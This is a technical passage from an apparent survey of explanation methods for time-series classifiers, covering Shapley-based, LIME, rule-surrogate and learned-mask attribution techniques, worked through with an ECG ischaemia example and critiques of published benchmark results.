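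Occlusion also assigns zero importance to redundant channels, as with the saturated inputs in the DeepLIFT example. Suppose leads V5 and V6 both show a lowered ST segment, and the network gives ischaemia a probability of 0.9 if at least one of them does and 0.1 otherwise. Each lead scores zero when replaced alone, although replacing both would cut the probability by 0.8. Testing pairs would detect this case, but 600 windows form 179,700 pairs, and the test would still miss redundancy among three leads.

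TimeREISE uses random masks, each of which keeps some stretches in some channels and sets the rest of the series to zero. The masks vary in how much they keep and how long the stretches are. A value's score is the average class probability over the masks that keep it. If each lead has a 50% chance of being kept, the average is 0.9 over the masks that keep V5 and 0.7 over those that keep an irrelevant lead, so V5 now stands out. The number of model runs depends on the number of masks and not directly on T × D.

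### Shapley values

The Shapley value deals with overlap by considering every combination of inputs. It comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among the players who earned it together. In this setting the players are inputs and the payout is the class probability. Let N be the set of all n inputs, and let v(S) be the output when only the inputs in the subset S keep their real values. The score of input i is

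φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the amount that i adds to S, a subset, or coalition, that lacks it. The scores therefore add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the output on the real input and the output with everything replaced. *WindowSHAP* (Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues) defines v(S) as the average output over inputs that share the values in S. Common implementations instead fill in the other values from a fixed background, whether or not it fits the values in S, which can give different scores.

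Two leads can be added in only two orders. Suppose the network's output is 0.9 when the lowered ST segment is present in both V5 and V6, and 0.1 otherwise. V5 adds 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 if it comes first and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 if it comes second. Its score is the average, 0.4, and V6 gets the same. Now suppose either lead alone gives 0.5. V5 then adds 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 if it comes first and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 if it comes second, so each lead again scores 0.4. The redundant case also gives each lead 0.4.

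| How the network uses V5 and V6 | Neither | One alone | Both | Shapley score of each | Occlusion score of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Each adds half | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Either is enough | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |

The two leads' Shapley values must add up to 0.8, and they must be equal because the leads have interchangeable roles. Each lead therefore scores 0.4, whatever the model outputs for one lead alone. If the V5 electrode comes loose, the probability of ischaemia could fall to 0.1, fall to 0.5 or stay at 0.9, and a cardiologist can't tell which from the Shapley values. Occlusion distinguishes these three cases because it measures the output with one lead removed, but its scores add up to 1.6, 0.8 and 0 respectively, so they can't serve as shares of the output. A separate interaction term, v(both) − v(V5) − v(V6)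 + v(neither), also distinguishes the cases, with values of 0.8, 0 and −0.8.

### LIME and KernelSHAP as linear fits

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the network near one input. Schlegel, Vo and colleagues (2021), in *TS-MULE*, describe how it works on a series:

1. Divide the series into m segments.
2. Make many copies of the series. In each copy, keep some segments and replace the others. Record the choice as a list z, with z_i = 1 if segment i stays and 0 if it doesn't.
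3. Run the network on every copy.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the network's outputs from the lists. Its coefficients are the segments' scores.

If h(z) is the copy that belongs to the list z, the fit minimises

Σ_z π(z) · [ F_c(h(z)) − w₀ − Σ_i w_i z_i ]²

In LIME, the weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original.

KernelSHAP is the best-known method for estimating Shapley values. It minimises the same sum with a different weight, which Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *TimeSHAP*, give as

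π(z) = (m − 1) / [ C(m, |z|) · |z| · (m − |z|) ]

where |z| is the number of segments kept and C(m, |z|) is the number of ways to choose them. With these weights and all coalitions included, the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values. For 10 segments, a copy that keeps one segment has a weight of 0.1, while a copy that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. Copies that keep everything or nothing have infinite weight, so the linear model must match the network exactly on those two.

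In the two-lead example, this forces w₀ = 0.1 and w₁ + w₂ = 0.8, and the best fit is 0.4 each in all three cases. The linear model then predicts 0.5 for one lead alone. The true output is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, so the prediction is too high by 0.4, correct, or too low by 0.4. The fitting error contains the information that the scores lose, and publishing it alongside the map would require no extra work. LIME's coefficients also depend on how it weights the perturbed copies. If the weights fall off so steeply that the copy with both leads replaced hardly counts, the coefficients approach the occlusion scores.

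It is also unclear which copies should count as close to a series. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) asks whether "local" should mean adjacent in time or similar in past values. It also warns that LIME's usual random noise breaks the dependence between successive values, and that explanations for neighbouring time steps may differ drastically even when the model is stable. Mercier and colleagues tested stability on a convolutional classifier by changing the input very slightly and recomputing the maps. Averaged over their datasets, the maps changed by 0.2182 for LIME and 0.0533 for TimeREISE. Smoothness accounts for part of that difference, and a smooth map isn't necessarily faithful.

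### Making the Shapley sum affordable

The exact Shapley sum requires the model's output for every coalition, and n players form 2ⁿ coalitions. For the example ECG, that number depends on how a player is defined.

| Player | Number of players | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| One reading in one lead | 60,000 | 2^60,000, a number with 18,062 digits |
| One second of one lead | 120 | about 1.3 × 10³⁶ |
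| One lead for the whole recording | 12 | 4,096 |
| One second of all leads | 10 | 1,024 |

Zhao and colleagues describe a variant that reduces the count from 2^(T·D) to D · 2^T by treating the channels one at a time. That still leaves 12 · 2^5,000 for the ECG, so any practical method has to group time steps, sample coalitions, or both.

**TimeSHAP** scores events by replacing all channels at a time step with their training averages, and scores channels by replacing one channel for the whole sequence. Bento and colleagues developed it for a recurrent network that detects bank fraud from sequences of logins, transactions and changes to account settings. The median sequence had about 139 events, so the 32,000 coalitions they sampled were roughly 10⁻³⁶ per cent of all those possible.

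The remedy is to merge old events into one player. The algorithm splits the sequence just before the latest event and computes exact Shapley values for the two parts, which takes only four coalitions. It then moves the split back one event at a time until the older part's score falls below a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.025, the median length fell from 138.5 to 14, and the share of sequences short enough for exact values rose from 10.0% to 58.3%. Over ten runs, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 1.71 to 0.98 times their mean, so a typical score still varied from run to run by about as much as its own size.

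TimeSHAP scores a cell (one channel at one event) individually only if both its event and its channel score highly, and it merges the other cells into groups. In an example with 60 events and 10 channels, two events and three channels score highly, which leaves 13 players instead of 600. An important cell can be hidden in a group if neither its event nor its channel scores highly overall.

The fraud results show why the whole sequence matters. The latest event accounted for 41% of the score on average, but in one sequence it contributed 0.001, while an event four steps earlier contributed 0.48. The client's age also scored highly. A later audit independently found more false alarms for older clients, but it did not confirm that the size of the age score was right. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024)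 adapts the method to intensive-care models that make a prediction at every step and explains each prediction from the steps up to that time.

Nayebi and colleagues object that TimeSHAP assumes early events are unimportant, which fails if the decisive anomaly comes early. The objection is only partly fair, because the algorithm checks the combined score of the older events before merging them. An early anomaly with a large score would stop the merging and leave a long unmerged sequence. The more serious risk is that the algorithm merges two old events because their scores, say +0.3 and −0.3, cancel out.

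**WindowSHAP**, which Nayebi and colleagues propose instead, makes each player a window of one channel. They also have a statistical reason for grouping. When many neighbouring readings carry the same information, Shapley values divide the credit into a large number of tiny scores, and a window collects it again. The method has three versions:

- The stationary version cuts every channel into windows of equal length.
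- The sliding version moves one window along the series. At each position it treats the inside and the outside of the window as separate players in every channel, and it then averages the scores of the windows that contain a given time step.
- The dynamic version starts with one window for the whole series and halves any window whose score exceeds a threshold, until none does or the number of windows reaches a limit.

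On a network with 62 variables and 120 hourly steps, KernelSHAP took 104 seconds and about 90 gigabytes of memory for one explanation. WindowSHAP cut the processor time by 80% by merging every ten adjacent hours into one window. That still leaves 62 × 12 = 744 players, too many to compute Shapley values exactly, so the scores remain estimates. Nayebi and colleagues tested three clinical networks with 50 patient samples each. Replacing the values that WindowSHAP ranked highest usually raised the networks' error at least as much as replacing those ranked highest by KernelSHAP or TimeSHAP. But on brain-injury records WindowSHAP did not differ significantly from TimeSHAP, and KernelSHAP was slightly ahead in one of the two tests on MIMIC-III, the intensive-care dataset.

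Nayebi and colleagues consider it an advantage that opposite scores cancel within a window, because they treat a window with a low total as insignificant. That is reasonable if the opposite scores are noise. But the total is also near zero if one wave in the window supports ischaemia and another counts against it, and the dynamic version will never split the window to find them.

**TSHAP** reduces the game to two players. Le Nguyen and Ifrim, in *TSHAP*, slide a window w along a single-channel series and treat everything outside it as the other player. The Shapley value of the window is then

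φ(w) = ½ [ F(x) − F(x without w) + F(w alone) − F ]

The first two terms are the occlusion score, and the last two measure how much the output changes when the window alone is added to the background. Two of the four outputs are the same for every window, so each new window takes only two model runs. A time step's score is the average, over all windows that contain it, of φ(w) divided by the window's length.

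Le Nguyen and Ifrim call these values exact, which is true of the two-player game, but the windows would get different values as separate players. Suppose a recording contains three abnormal heartbeats, and any one of them is enough to raise the output from 0.1 to 0.9. As three players, they would share the 0.8 increase equally and score about 0.27 each. In TSHAP, a window around any one of them scores ½(0.9 − 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4, so the three scores add up to 1.2. The formula finds redundant patterns that occlusion misses, but its scores need not add up to the total change in output.

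Windows can spread a sharp peak over its surroundings. A variant of TSHAP therefore joins consecutive high-scoring windows into one region and scores the region as a whole. On a synthetic test, this raised precision from 0.486 to 0.952 and lowered recall from 0.975 to 0.780. In the same test, ordinary occlusion over ten segments reached a combined precision-recall score (F1) of 0.740 in 0.39 seconds, and sampled Shapley values reached 0.742 in 7.86 seconds. The extra coalitions barely improved F1, although they might help more on a task with stronger interactions.

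*GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) extends grouping to the channels. It clusters channels that are statistically dependent on each other, based on pairwise measurements, and then looks for change points separately in each cluster. Each player is one cluster during one segment, and the method averages each player's contribution over random orderings of the players. For an ECG, this could put leads II and III into one player. That avoids splitting their shared information arbitrarily, but the attribution can't show which of the two leads the network used.

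### Where to cut and what to put in

The results of all these methods depend on where the series is cut into segments. If a cut falls in the middle of the ST segment, each half may look unimportant. Several papers have therefore tried to determine the cuts from the data. *LIMESegment* (Sivill and Flach, 2022) splits the series into short windows, finds the closest match for each one, and cuts where adjacent windows have different matches. It replaces segments with the background frequency of the series instead of a constant, to make the altered copies more realistic. Other methods draw replacements from a trained generator.

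TS-MULE offers six ways to cut a series into segments for LIME. One uses equal windows and another uses windows that grow longer towards the end. Three use the matrix profile, which lists each subsequence's distance to its nearest match elsewhere in the series. The last cuts wherever the values move into a different range. Schlegel and colleagues tested all six on forecasting models by replacing the highest-scoring values with zeros and dividing the change in forecasting error by the change from altering random positions. A ratio above 1 means the explanation did better than chance.

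Equal windows worked well on inputs of 24 steps. On a traffic dataset with 72 steps, cutting at steep slopes in the matrix profile scored 9.29 for a recurrent network, while the growing windows scored 0.62. For a second network on the same data, five of the six methods scored between 0.01 and 0.44, worse than chance. These five included a method that had worked well for the recurrent network. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that the second network's poor forecasts may explain the low scores.

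Evidence from classifiers gives less support for elaborate segmentation. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared eight segmentation methods on five datasets and four classifiers, one of them a deep network. It concludes that the number of segments matters more than the method, and that segments of equal length usually do as well as any others. On four of the datasets, the elaborate methods produced nearly equal segments anyway. The exception was a set of star brightness records with 4,767 time points, where some methods produced very long and very short segments and the ranking of methods depended on the replacement values used in the test.

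Papadeas and colleagues also found that explanations score better when each segment's score is divided by its length before the map is drawn. Without this division, every step receives the segment's full score, so a 100-step segment with a score of 0.4 contributes 40 to the map's total. WindowSHAP already included the division. It helped considerably when segments varied in length, though it makes no difference when they are all equally long.

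A newer approach divides the series around patterns that matter for classification instead of at changes in the signal. *ShapeX* (2025) learns shapelets, aligns the segments with them and computes Shapley values for those segments. *timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč et al., 2020) also defines the players in the Shapley calculation as frequency bands or as statistics of the whole series.

The replacement values matter at least as much. Le Nguyen and Ifrim trained a classifier on each of 49 two-class datasets and gave it a series of zeros. In 42 cases it chose a class with a probability above 0.95, so zeros were not a neutral input. This matters because Shapley values explain the difference between the output on x and the output on the background. If a classifier gives both a patient's ECG and a flat-line background a 0.99 probability of being "normal", there is no difference to explain and the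 scores must add up to zero.

They recommend a background for which the classifier's output favours no class, near 0.5 for two classes. To test this, they wrote a small program that classifies a series by estimating the frequencies of two waves in it, and they used its rule to assign the correct scores. With a zero background, the similarity between TSHAP's map and those scores was −0.174, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. It was 0.708 with the average training series and 0.911 with the recommended kind of background. Using all the training series gave 0.906 but took about 100 times as long.

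Papadeas and colleagues, by contrast, found little difference between zero and average backgrounds in most cases. The disagreement may come from their scoring. They had no correct explanations to compare against, so they measured how the output changed when they altered high-scoring values, and their two scoring methods sometimes gave opposite results about which background was better. On real data, Le Nguyen and Ifrim judged maps by setting the top 10% of values to zero, although their own experiment had shown that zeros can carry information. By that measure, LIMESegment came second of ten methods on average over five datasets, but on the synthetic data its F1 score of 0.208 was below the 0.275 of a random map.

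### Surrogates that return rules or trees

A linear surrogate returns one score per segment, so it can't express a statement such as "the label is ischaemia if the ST segment is low in both V5 and V6", whereas rules and decision trees can. They can also serve as classifiers on their own, but *Understanding Any Time Series Classifier with a Subsequence-based Explainer* notes that interpretable classifiers built on subsequences are far less accurate and stable than black-box models, especially on noisy data. The alternative is to keep the network and fit the rules to its outputs.

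LASTS, the method in that paper, explains a single prediction with a map of important regions, artificial series that resemble the input and get the same or a different label, and rules about whether the series contains certain subsequences. ERCIM News' *An Explanation That LASTS* describes a later version that also covers multivariate series. Readers can look for the subsequences in the trace, but the rules apply only near the input they explain.

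Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio (2024), in *A global model-agnostic rule-based XAI method based on Parameterized Event Primitives*, fit one tree to a network's behaviour over a whole dataset:

1. Find every rise, fall, local maximum and local minimum in each test series. Describe a rise or fall by its start, duration and average slope, and a maximum or minimum by its time and value.
2. Group similar events into clusters.
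3. Count how many events from each cluster occur in each series.
4. Train a decision tree on 70% of the series to predict the network's label from these counts, and test it on the other 30%.

The main measure is fidelity, the share of test series on which the tree and the network give the same label. Robustness is the share of series for which the tree keeps its label after a small change that leaves the network's label the same. Mekonnen and colleagues used four single-channel datasets and two networks, and the table gives their averages for the purely convolutional network.

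| Dataset | Network accuracy | Tree fidelity | Tree accuracy | Robustness | Nodes in tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200 (heartbeats) | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 10 |
| GunPoint (hand movements) | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 12 |
| FordA (engine noise) | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 42 |
| FordB (noisier engine recordings) | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 42 |

Fidelity of 0.84 to 0.89 is respectable for such small trees, but in ECG200 a rule that always chose the majority class would agree with an accurate network about two-thirds of the time, because 133 of the 200 heartbeats belong to that class. The network's test set had 50 series, which leaves only 15 for testing each tree. The GunPoint figures also can't all describe the same networks and series. A tree that agrees with a 99% accurate network on 88% of series must be at least 87% accurate overall, but the tree's reported accuracy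 is 74%.

The robustness column best shows whether the tree and the network decide for the same reasons. On GunPoint, changes that left the network's label the same altered the tree's label 36% of the time, so the tree was reacting to details that did not affect the network's decision. Mekonnen and colleagues say that more measures are needed to establish faithfulness, and that trees for multivariate series may be harder to read.

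*Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa, 2025) starts from attribution maps instead. PHAR keeps the readings with the highest LIME or SHAP scores, varies them randomly around their actual values, and looks for intervals within which the network's label stays the same. These intervals form a rule, which a series satisfies if every selected reading lies in its interval. The rule's coverage is the share of test series that satisfy it, and its confidence is the share of those series that the network assigns to the rule's class. PHAR can also merge the rules from several explainers, for example by keeping a small subset of their conditions.

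Across 43 datasets, 81.4% of them single-channel, merging explainers selectively usually scored higher than a single explainer's rules on a combined measure of confidence and coverage. Keeping every condition from every explainer raised the average rule length from 23.6 to 42.6 conditions, which few people would find readable.

A rule's confidence can be uninformative when its coverage is low, as one heartbeat from ECG200 shows. The SHAP rule has conditions on steps 4 to 6, 10 to 11 and 22 to 30, while the LIME rule mostly concerns steps 36 to 56 and the flat stretch near the end. Both have a confidence of 1.00, although they explain the same decision very differently. Both also have a coverage of 0.02. The test set is a quarter of the 200 heartbeats, or 50 series, so each rule covers only one, which must be the one it was made to explain. Its confidence is then automatically 1.00. A third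 rule, from Anchor, a method that searches for rules directly, uses only steps 42 and 51. It covers about ten series and matches the network's prediction for nine of them.

More data would make these estimates more reliable, but two models could still give the same labels for different reasons. The network in the earlier example detects an electrical hum instead of ischaemia, and labels a recording ischaemic whenever it finds the hum. Suppose the test set has 50 ischaemic recordings, 47 of them with the hum, and 50 healthy ones, two of them with the hum. A surrogate tree that uses only the ST segment labels all 100 correctly. It agrees with the network on 47 ischaemic and 48 healthy recordings, so its fidelity is 95%, even though it doesn't show that the network relies on the hum.

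The five disagreements are the only evidence of the difference, and an analyst could easily dismiss them as the network's errors. A better test would use recordings that contain only one of the two signs, such as healthy ECGs with the hum added. The network would call them ischaemic and the tree would call them healthy, so fidelity on those recordings would be zero. However, an analyst can design that test only if they already suspect the hum.

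## Learned masks and generated replacements

The constants and averages that occlusion and Shapley methods usually put in place of removed values can create out-of-distribution inputs. One remedy is to train a generator, a model that fills the gap with readings that could plausibly have occurred there. Another is to learn the attribution map itself as a mask M, a T by D table of numbers between 0 and 1 that says how much of each value to keep. Most mask methods combine the input with a replacement b:

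x̃ = M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ b

Training adjusts M so that the network produces nearly the same output for x̃ as for x, while a penalty limits how much of the input M keeps. If this works, the parts that the mask keeps are enough to produce nearly the same output.

### Generated readings: FIT and WinIT

*What went wrong and when?* (2020) introduced FIT for models that update their prediction at every step, such as an intensive-care model that estimates the risk of death each hour. FIT scores an observation by how much information it adds about the model's output. For a set of channels S at step t, the score is

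FIT(S, t) = KL( p(y | x_{1:t}) ‖ p(y | x_{1:t−1}) ) − KL( p(y | x_{1:t}) ‖ p(y | x_{1:t−1}, x_{S,t}) )

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. The first term measures how far the prediction moved when all of step t's readings arrived. The second measures how far the prediction would still be from its value given all of them if only the readings in S were known. To compute the second term, FIT uses a generator to draw values for the other channels, given the past and the readings in S, and averages the model's output over these draws.

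Suppose the estimated risk of death rises from 0.1 to 0.5 in an hour, and the new blood pressure reading alone would have raised it to 0.4. The first term is 0.511 and the second is 0.020, so blood pressure scores the difference, 0.490. If the new heart rate reading alone would have lowered the risk to 0.05, its second term is 0.830 and it scores −0.320. The sign shows whether a reading moved the prediction towards or away from its final value, but not which class the reading supports.

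Realistic replacements introduce their own error, because they can give a high score to an input that the network ignores. For example, a pump may have two temperature sensors side by side, and the network may use only the first. The generator can fill in the first sensor's reading almost exactly from the second's, so the second sensor gets nearly the full score. This error grows as the generator becomes more accurate.

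FIT also misses delayed effects, because it looks only at the prediction made when a reading arrives. *What went wrong and when?* notes that covering delays would require a generator that models several steps. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (2021) addresses this problem with WinIT. It computes I(S, a, b), the importance of the readings in S at step a for the prediction at a later step b, and adds up the results over a window of N steps:

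WinIT(S, a) = Σ_{b=a}^{a+N−1} I(S, a, b)

If a potassium reading adds 0.02 at once and 0.05, 0.40 and 0.10 over the next three hours, it scores 0.02 with N = 1, 0.07 with N = 2 and 0.57 with N = 4. To choose N, the user therefore needs some idea of how long effects take to appear.

Neither formula suits a classifier that gives one label at the end of the series. For the example ECG, the only prediction is at step 5,000, so FIT would score only the last reading of each lead. WinIT would need a window of 5,000 steps to include the first heartbeat.

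### Dynamask: one mask per series

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, leave the network fixed and fit a separate mask to each series. Their method, Dynamask, minimises L_e + λ_a · L_a + λ_c · L_c, where

L_e = −Σ_c F_c(x) · log F_c(x̃)
L_a = ‖ sort(M) − r_a ‖²
L_c = Σ_{t,d} | m_{t+1,d} − m_{t,d} |

The first term is smallest when the network gives x̃ the same class probabilities as x. The second sorts the mask's entries and compares them with a list r_a that has the desired share a of ones. For a = 0.05 on the example ECG, r_a is 57,000 zeros followed by 3,000 ones. The comparison limits the mask's area and pushes its entries towards 0 or 1. The third term penalises jumps in the mask from one time step to the next.

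Dynamask needs no separate b, because it blurs each value with its neighbours in the same channel:

x̃_{t,d} = Σ_{t′} x_{t′,d} · g(t − t′) / Σ_{t′} g(t − t′), with g(u) = exp(−u² / 2σ²) and σ = σ_max · (1 − m_{t,d})

A mask entry of 1 leaves the value unchanged, and smaller entries average it with neighboring readings over a wider window. At σ = 1, a spike one reading wide drops to 40% of its height.

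Blurring avoids replacing values with an arbitrary constant, but it can't remove a level that lasts much longer than the blur is wide. Crabbé and van der Schaar set the maximum blur width, σ_max, to a single time step in their synthetic tests. On the example ECG, that would average over a few milliseconds and leave a lowered ST segment just as low. The model's output would stay the same, so the mask could drop the segment and the map would show it as unimportant. A much wider blur would change the segment, but it would also smear the neighbouring QRS complex into it.

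The optimiser starts with every mask entry at 0.5 and typically takes 1,000 steps. The weight on the area term grows during the run, so the optimiser first finds useful values and then makes the mask nearly binary. Users can repeat the search for several mask areas and keep the smallest mask that reproduces the output closely enough. In a test with 200 time steps and three channels, the search took 49.8 seconds per series on average.

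A deletion variant looks for the values whose blurring changes the output most. The choice between a preserving mask and a deletion mask matters when evidence is redundant. If a lowered ST segment in either V5 or V6 is enough for the label "ischaemia", a deletion mask has to cover both leads, while a small preserving mask needs only one, and which one it keeps may be arbitrary.

Part of Dynamask's advantage in the published tests comes from how recall was measured. In two of the tests, the model was a formula that summed the squares of 125 of the 2,500 inputs. All methods had a precision of at least 0.99, but Dynamask's recall was 0.58 and 0.68, while no other method exceeded 0.16. This measure averages recall over thresholds from 0 to 1, which favours nearly binary maps. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline scores each of the 125 inputs by its square, so a few extreme values get high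 scores and most get low ones. These scores accurately describe what each value contributed to the sum. Crabbé and van der Schaar also tried no mask area above 5%, which was exactly the share of inputs that mattered.

Their test on a trained recurrent network is more informative. One of three channels mattered at each step, so a third of the values were relevant. Dynamask separated relevant from irrelevant values much more sharply than Integrated Gradients. It gave 32% of the values a normalised score above 0.5, compared with 87% for Integrated Gradients, and its precision was 0.88 against 0.56. It also ranked the values somewhat better. The area under the precision-recall curve, which depends only on ranking, was 0.85 against 0.79.

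### Extrmask and ContraLSP: learned replacements

Extrmask, which Enguehard proposed in 2023, replaces the fixed blur with a recurrent network that produces b from the series and is trained together with the mask. The objective still rewards a matching output and a small mask, but it adds a penalty on the size of b. Without that penalty, there is a trivial solution in which the network copies the input (b = x) and the mask is zero everywhere, which leaves the output unchanged.

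The penalty discourages copying, but it pulls the replacement towards zero. On an ECG, this brings back the problem that zero looks like a normal ST segment. The replacement can still contain evidence for the label. If it includes a slightly lowered ST segment, the prediction depends less on whether the mask keeps the real one.

ContraLSP (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to make the replacement uninformative about the original label. A contrastive term moves each replacement away from the input's own group by pulling it towards some series and pushing it away from others. Sparsity terms push the mask's entries towards 0 or 1 and keep them smooth over time. However, a replacement that resembles another group can add evidence for another class. If the output for an ischaemic ECG changes, the cause may be the healthy-looking segment the method inserted as well as the abnormal one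 it removed.

### TimeX: a retrained copy of the network

Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency*, object that perturbed series may affect the original network like adversarial inputs, which are crafted to fool a network. Their method, TimeX, therefore gives masked series only to a copy of the network, which learns to handle them. It works as follows:

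1. A transformer reads the series and outputs a probability p_{t,d} of keeping each value. These probabilities are the attribution map.
2. TimeX draws a mask of zeros and ones from them. It replaces the dropped values with random noise that has the dataset's mean and variance at that time and channel, or tells the copy's attention layers to ignore them.
3. A copy of the network's encoder, the part that turns a series into a vector z before the final prediction, processes the masked series and produces z′.
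4. Training adjusts the transformer and the copy together.

The main loss compares pairs of series in a batch of size N:

L = (1/N²) Σ_{i,j} [ D(z_i, z_j) − D(z′_i, z′_j) ]²

Here D is the cosine similarity. If the original network represents two patients' ECGs as similar, the copy should represent the masked versions as similar too. A second loss trains the copy to match how much the original's predicted probabilities differ between the two patients in each pair. Because this loss compares only differences, it would not penalise a copy that swapped "healthy" and "ischaemic" throughout. Such a swap is unlikely when the copy starts from the original's weights, but it shows that the losses only loosely constrain the copy to match the original.

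TimeX uses binary masks because a mask with fractional values can preserve a pattern while ranking the importance of its parts wrongly. Suppose the label depends on whether the first reading is larger than the second, and the readings are 10 and 2. Multiplying them by mask values of 0.3 and 0.9 gives 3 and 1.8. The first is still larger, so the label stays the same, even though the mask gives the second reading three times the importance.

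Both losses were necessary. On FreqShapes, a synthetic dataset whose classes differ in the direction and frequency of spikes, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.832 with both losses, 0.232 with only the encoder loss and 0.263 with only the prediction loss. Training can also fail to converge, as it did for TimeX with an LSTM on SeqComb-MV, where the classes depend on rising and falling trends in different channels. TimeX scored 0.130 there, compared with 0.352 for WinIT.

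On real single-lead heartbeats with bundle branch block, TimeX scored 0.472 and Integrated Gradients 0.418. That test treats the QRS complex as the correct answer based on cardiologists' knowledge of the condition, so it measures plausibility. TimeX also learns a set of typical explanations, called landmarks, to help users compare maps.

### TimeX++ and the information bottleneck

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TimeX++*, start from the information bottleneck, a principle for keeping as little of the input as possible while still predicting the label. If X′ is the masked series and Y the label, the principle minimises

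I(X; X′) − α · I(X′; Y)

Mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Liu and colleagues use two constructed examples to show that the best solution to this problem can be a useless explanation.

The first failure is signalling. In one example, each reading in a series is randomly −1 or 1, and the label is 1 if the reading at one particular step is positive. The right explanation is that reading. But an explainer with access to the label can keep any reading of 1 when the label is 0, and any reading of −1 when the label is 1. The kept value then reveals the label perfectly and almost nothing else about the series, so the explanation satisfies the principle even though it points to an irrelevant step.

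The second failure is that the principle can select a longer explanation than necessary. Suppose the last reading is the sum of many earlier coin flips plus continuous noise, and the label depends only on whether this reading exceeds a threshold. The shortest explanation would keep only that reading. But a continuous number contains infinite information, so keeping all the coin flips is better under the principle. This example relies on perfect precision. A reading from a 16-bit sensor contains at most 16 bits of information, which is less than 20 coin flips contain.

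TimeX++ replaces both terms. To measure whether the kept values support the label, it gives a reconstructed series to the original network, which stays fixed, and compares the two outputs. The reconstruction comes from a conditioner, a small network that turns the mask and the input into a complete series. Training minimises

L_label + α · L_mask + β · (L_dist + L_ref)

L_label is the difference between the two outputs. L_dist pulls the reconstructed series towards the distribution of the real data. L_ref is the mean squared distance between the reconstruction and a simpler version in which noise fills the gaps. L_mask includes a penalty on jumps in time and, for each value,

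p · log(p / r) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p) / (1 − r))

Liu and colleagues derive this formula from penalties on the mask's size and uncertainty, but at their default of r = 0.5 it penalises neither. The penalty is zero when p = 0.5 and 0.693 when a value is certain to be kept or certain to be dropped. The formula therefore limits information by making the mask random. This draws the scores of values the network doesn't need towards 0.5 instead of 0, which affects how a map of the scores should be read.

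*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to counterfactuals by allowing changes only inside the mask. It sets r to 0.1 for counterfactuals, which does favour small masks, since the penalty is 2.303 for keeping a value with certainty and 0.105 for dropping it.

On the heartbeat data, TimeX++ raised the area under the precision-recall curve from TimeX's 0.472 to 0.660. It is less clear how much TimeX++ improves on TimeX in general, because results for learned explainers may not carry over between implementations. For a convolutional network on FreqShapes, Queen and colleagues originally reported 0.994 for TimeX, while Zheng and colleagues later obtained 0.749. The two papers' figures for Integrated Gradients were almost the same, at 0.996 and 0.991. TimeX++ scored 0.913 in this test, between the two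 TimeX results.

### How realistic the replacements are

Zheng and colleagues used four synthetic datasets to measure how far the altered series lie from the real data. The table compares TimeX++ with three simple ways of filling the gaps. One of its two measures, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the averages of two sets of series after a nonlinear transformation. On both measures, a lower value means the altered series are closer to the real data.

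| Dataset | Measure | Zeros | Average | Noise | TimeX++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | KL | 0.144 | 0.147 | 0.289 | 0.096 |
| FreqShapes | MMD | 0.077 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| SeqComb-UV | KL | 0.399 | 0.325 | 0.498 | 0.060 |
| SeqComb-UV | MMD | 0.167 | 0.111 | 0.009 | 0.078 |
| SeqComb-MV | KL | 0.739 | 0.455 | 0.721 | 0.038 |
| SeqComb-MV | MMD | 0.248 | 0.074 | 0.026 | 0.014 |
| LowVar | KL | 0.597 | 0.571 | 0.976 | 0.538 |
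| LowVar | MMD | 0.105 | 0.095 | 0.104 | 0.073 |

TimeX++ has the lowest KL divergence on every dataset, though the gain on LowVar is small. On SeqComb-UV, the single-channel version of SeqComb-MV, plain noise has a much lower MMD than TimeX++. The figures for FreqShapes and SeqComb-UV match those from 2024 after rounding, so they aren't new evidence.

The KL result is also partly expected, because TimeX++ trains its conditioner to reduce a KL divergence from the real data. More importantly, a conditioner that ignored the mask and copied every input would get a perfect score of zero on both measures. Realism is useful, but these scores don't show whether the method removed the evidence that the mask drops.

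### Training time, access and signs

Queen and colleagues timed three of the methods on 534 recordings of human movement (PAM, 17 channels and 600 steps) and 2,300 brain recordings (Epilepsy, one channel and 178 steps). The times are in seconds.

| Method | What it trains | PAM: training | PAM: explaining | Epilepsy: training | Epilepsy: explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinIT | A generator | 1,810 | 5,730 | 93.3 | 84.7 |
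| Dynamask | A new mask for each series | none | 102 | none | 358 |
| TimeX | A mask generator and a copy of the network | 580 | 1.04 | 247 | 1.07 |

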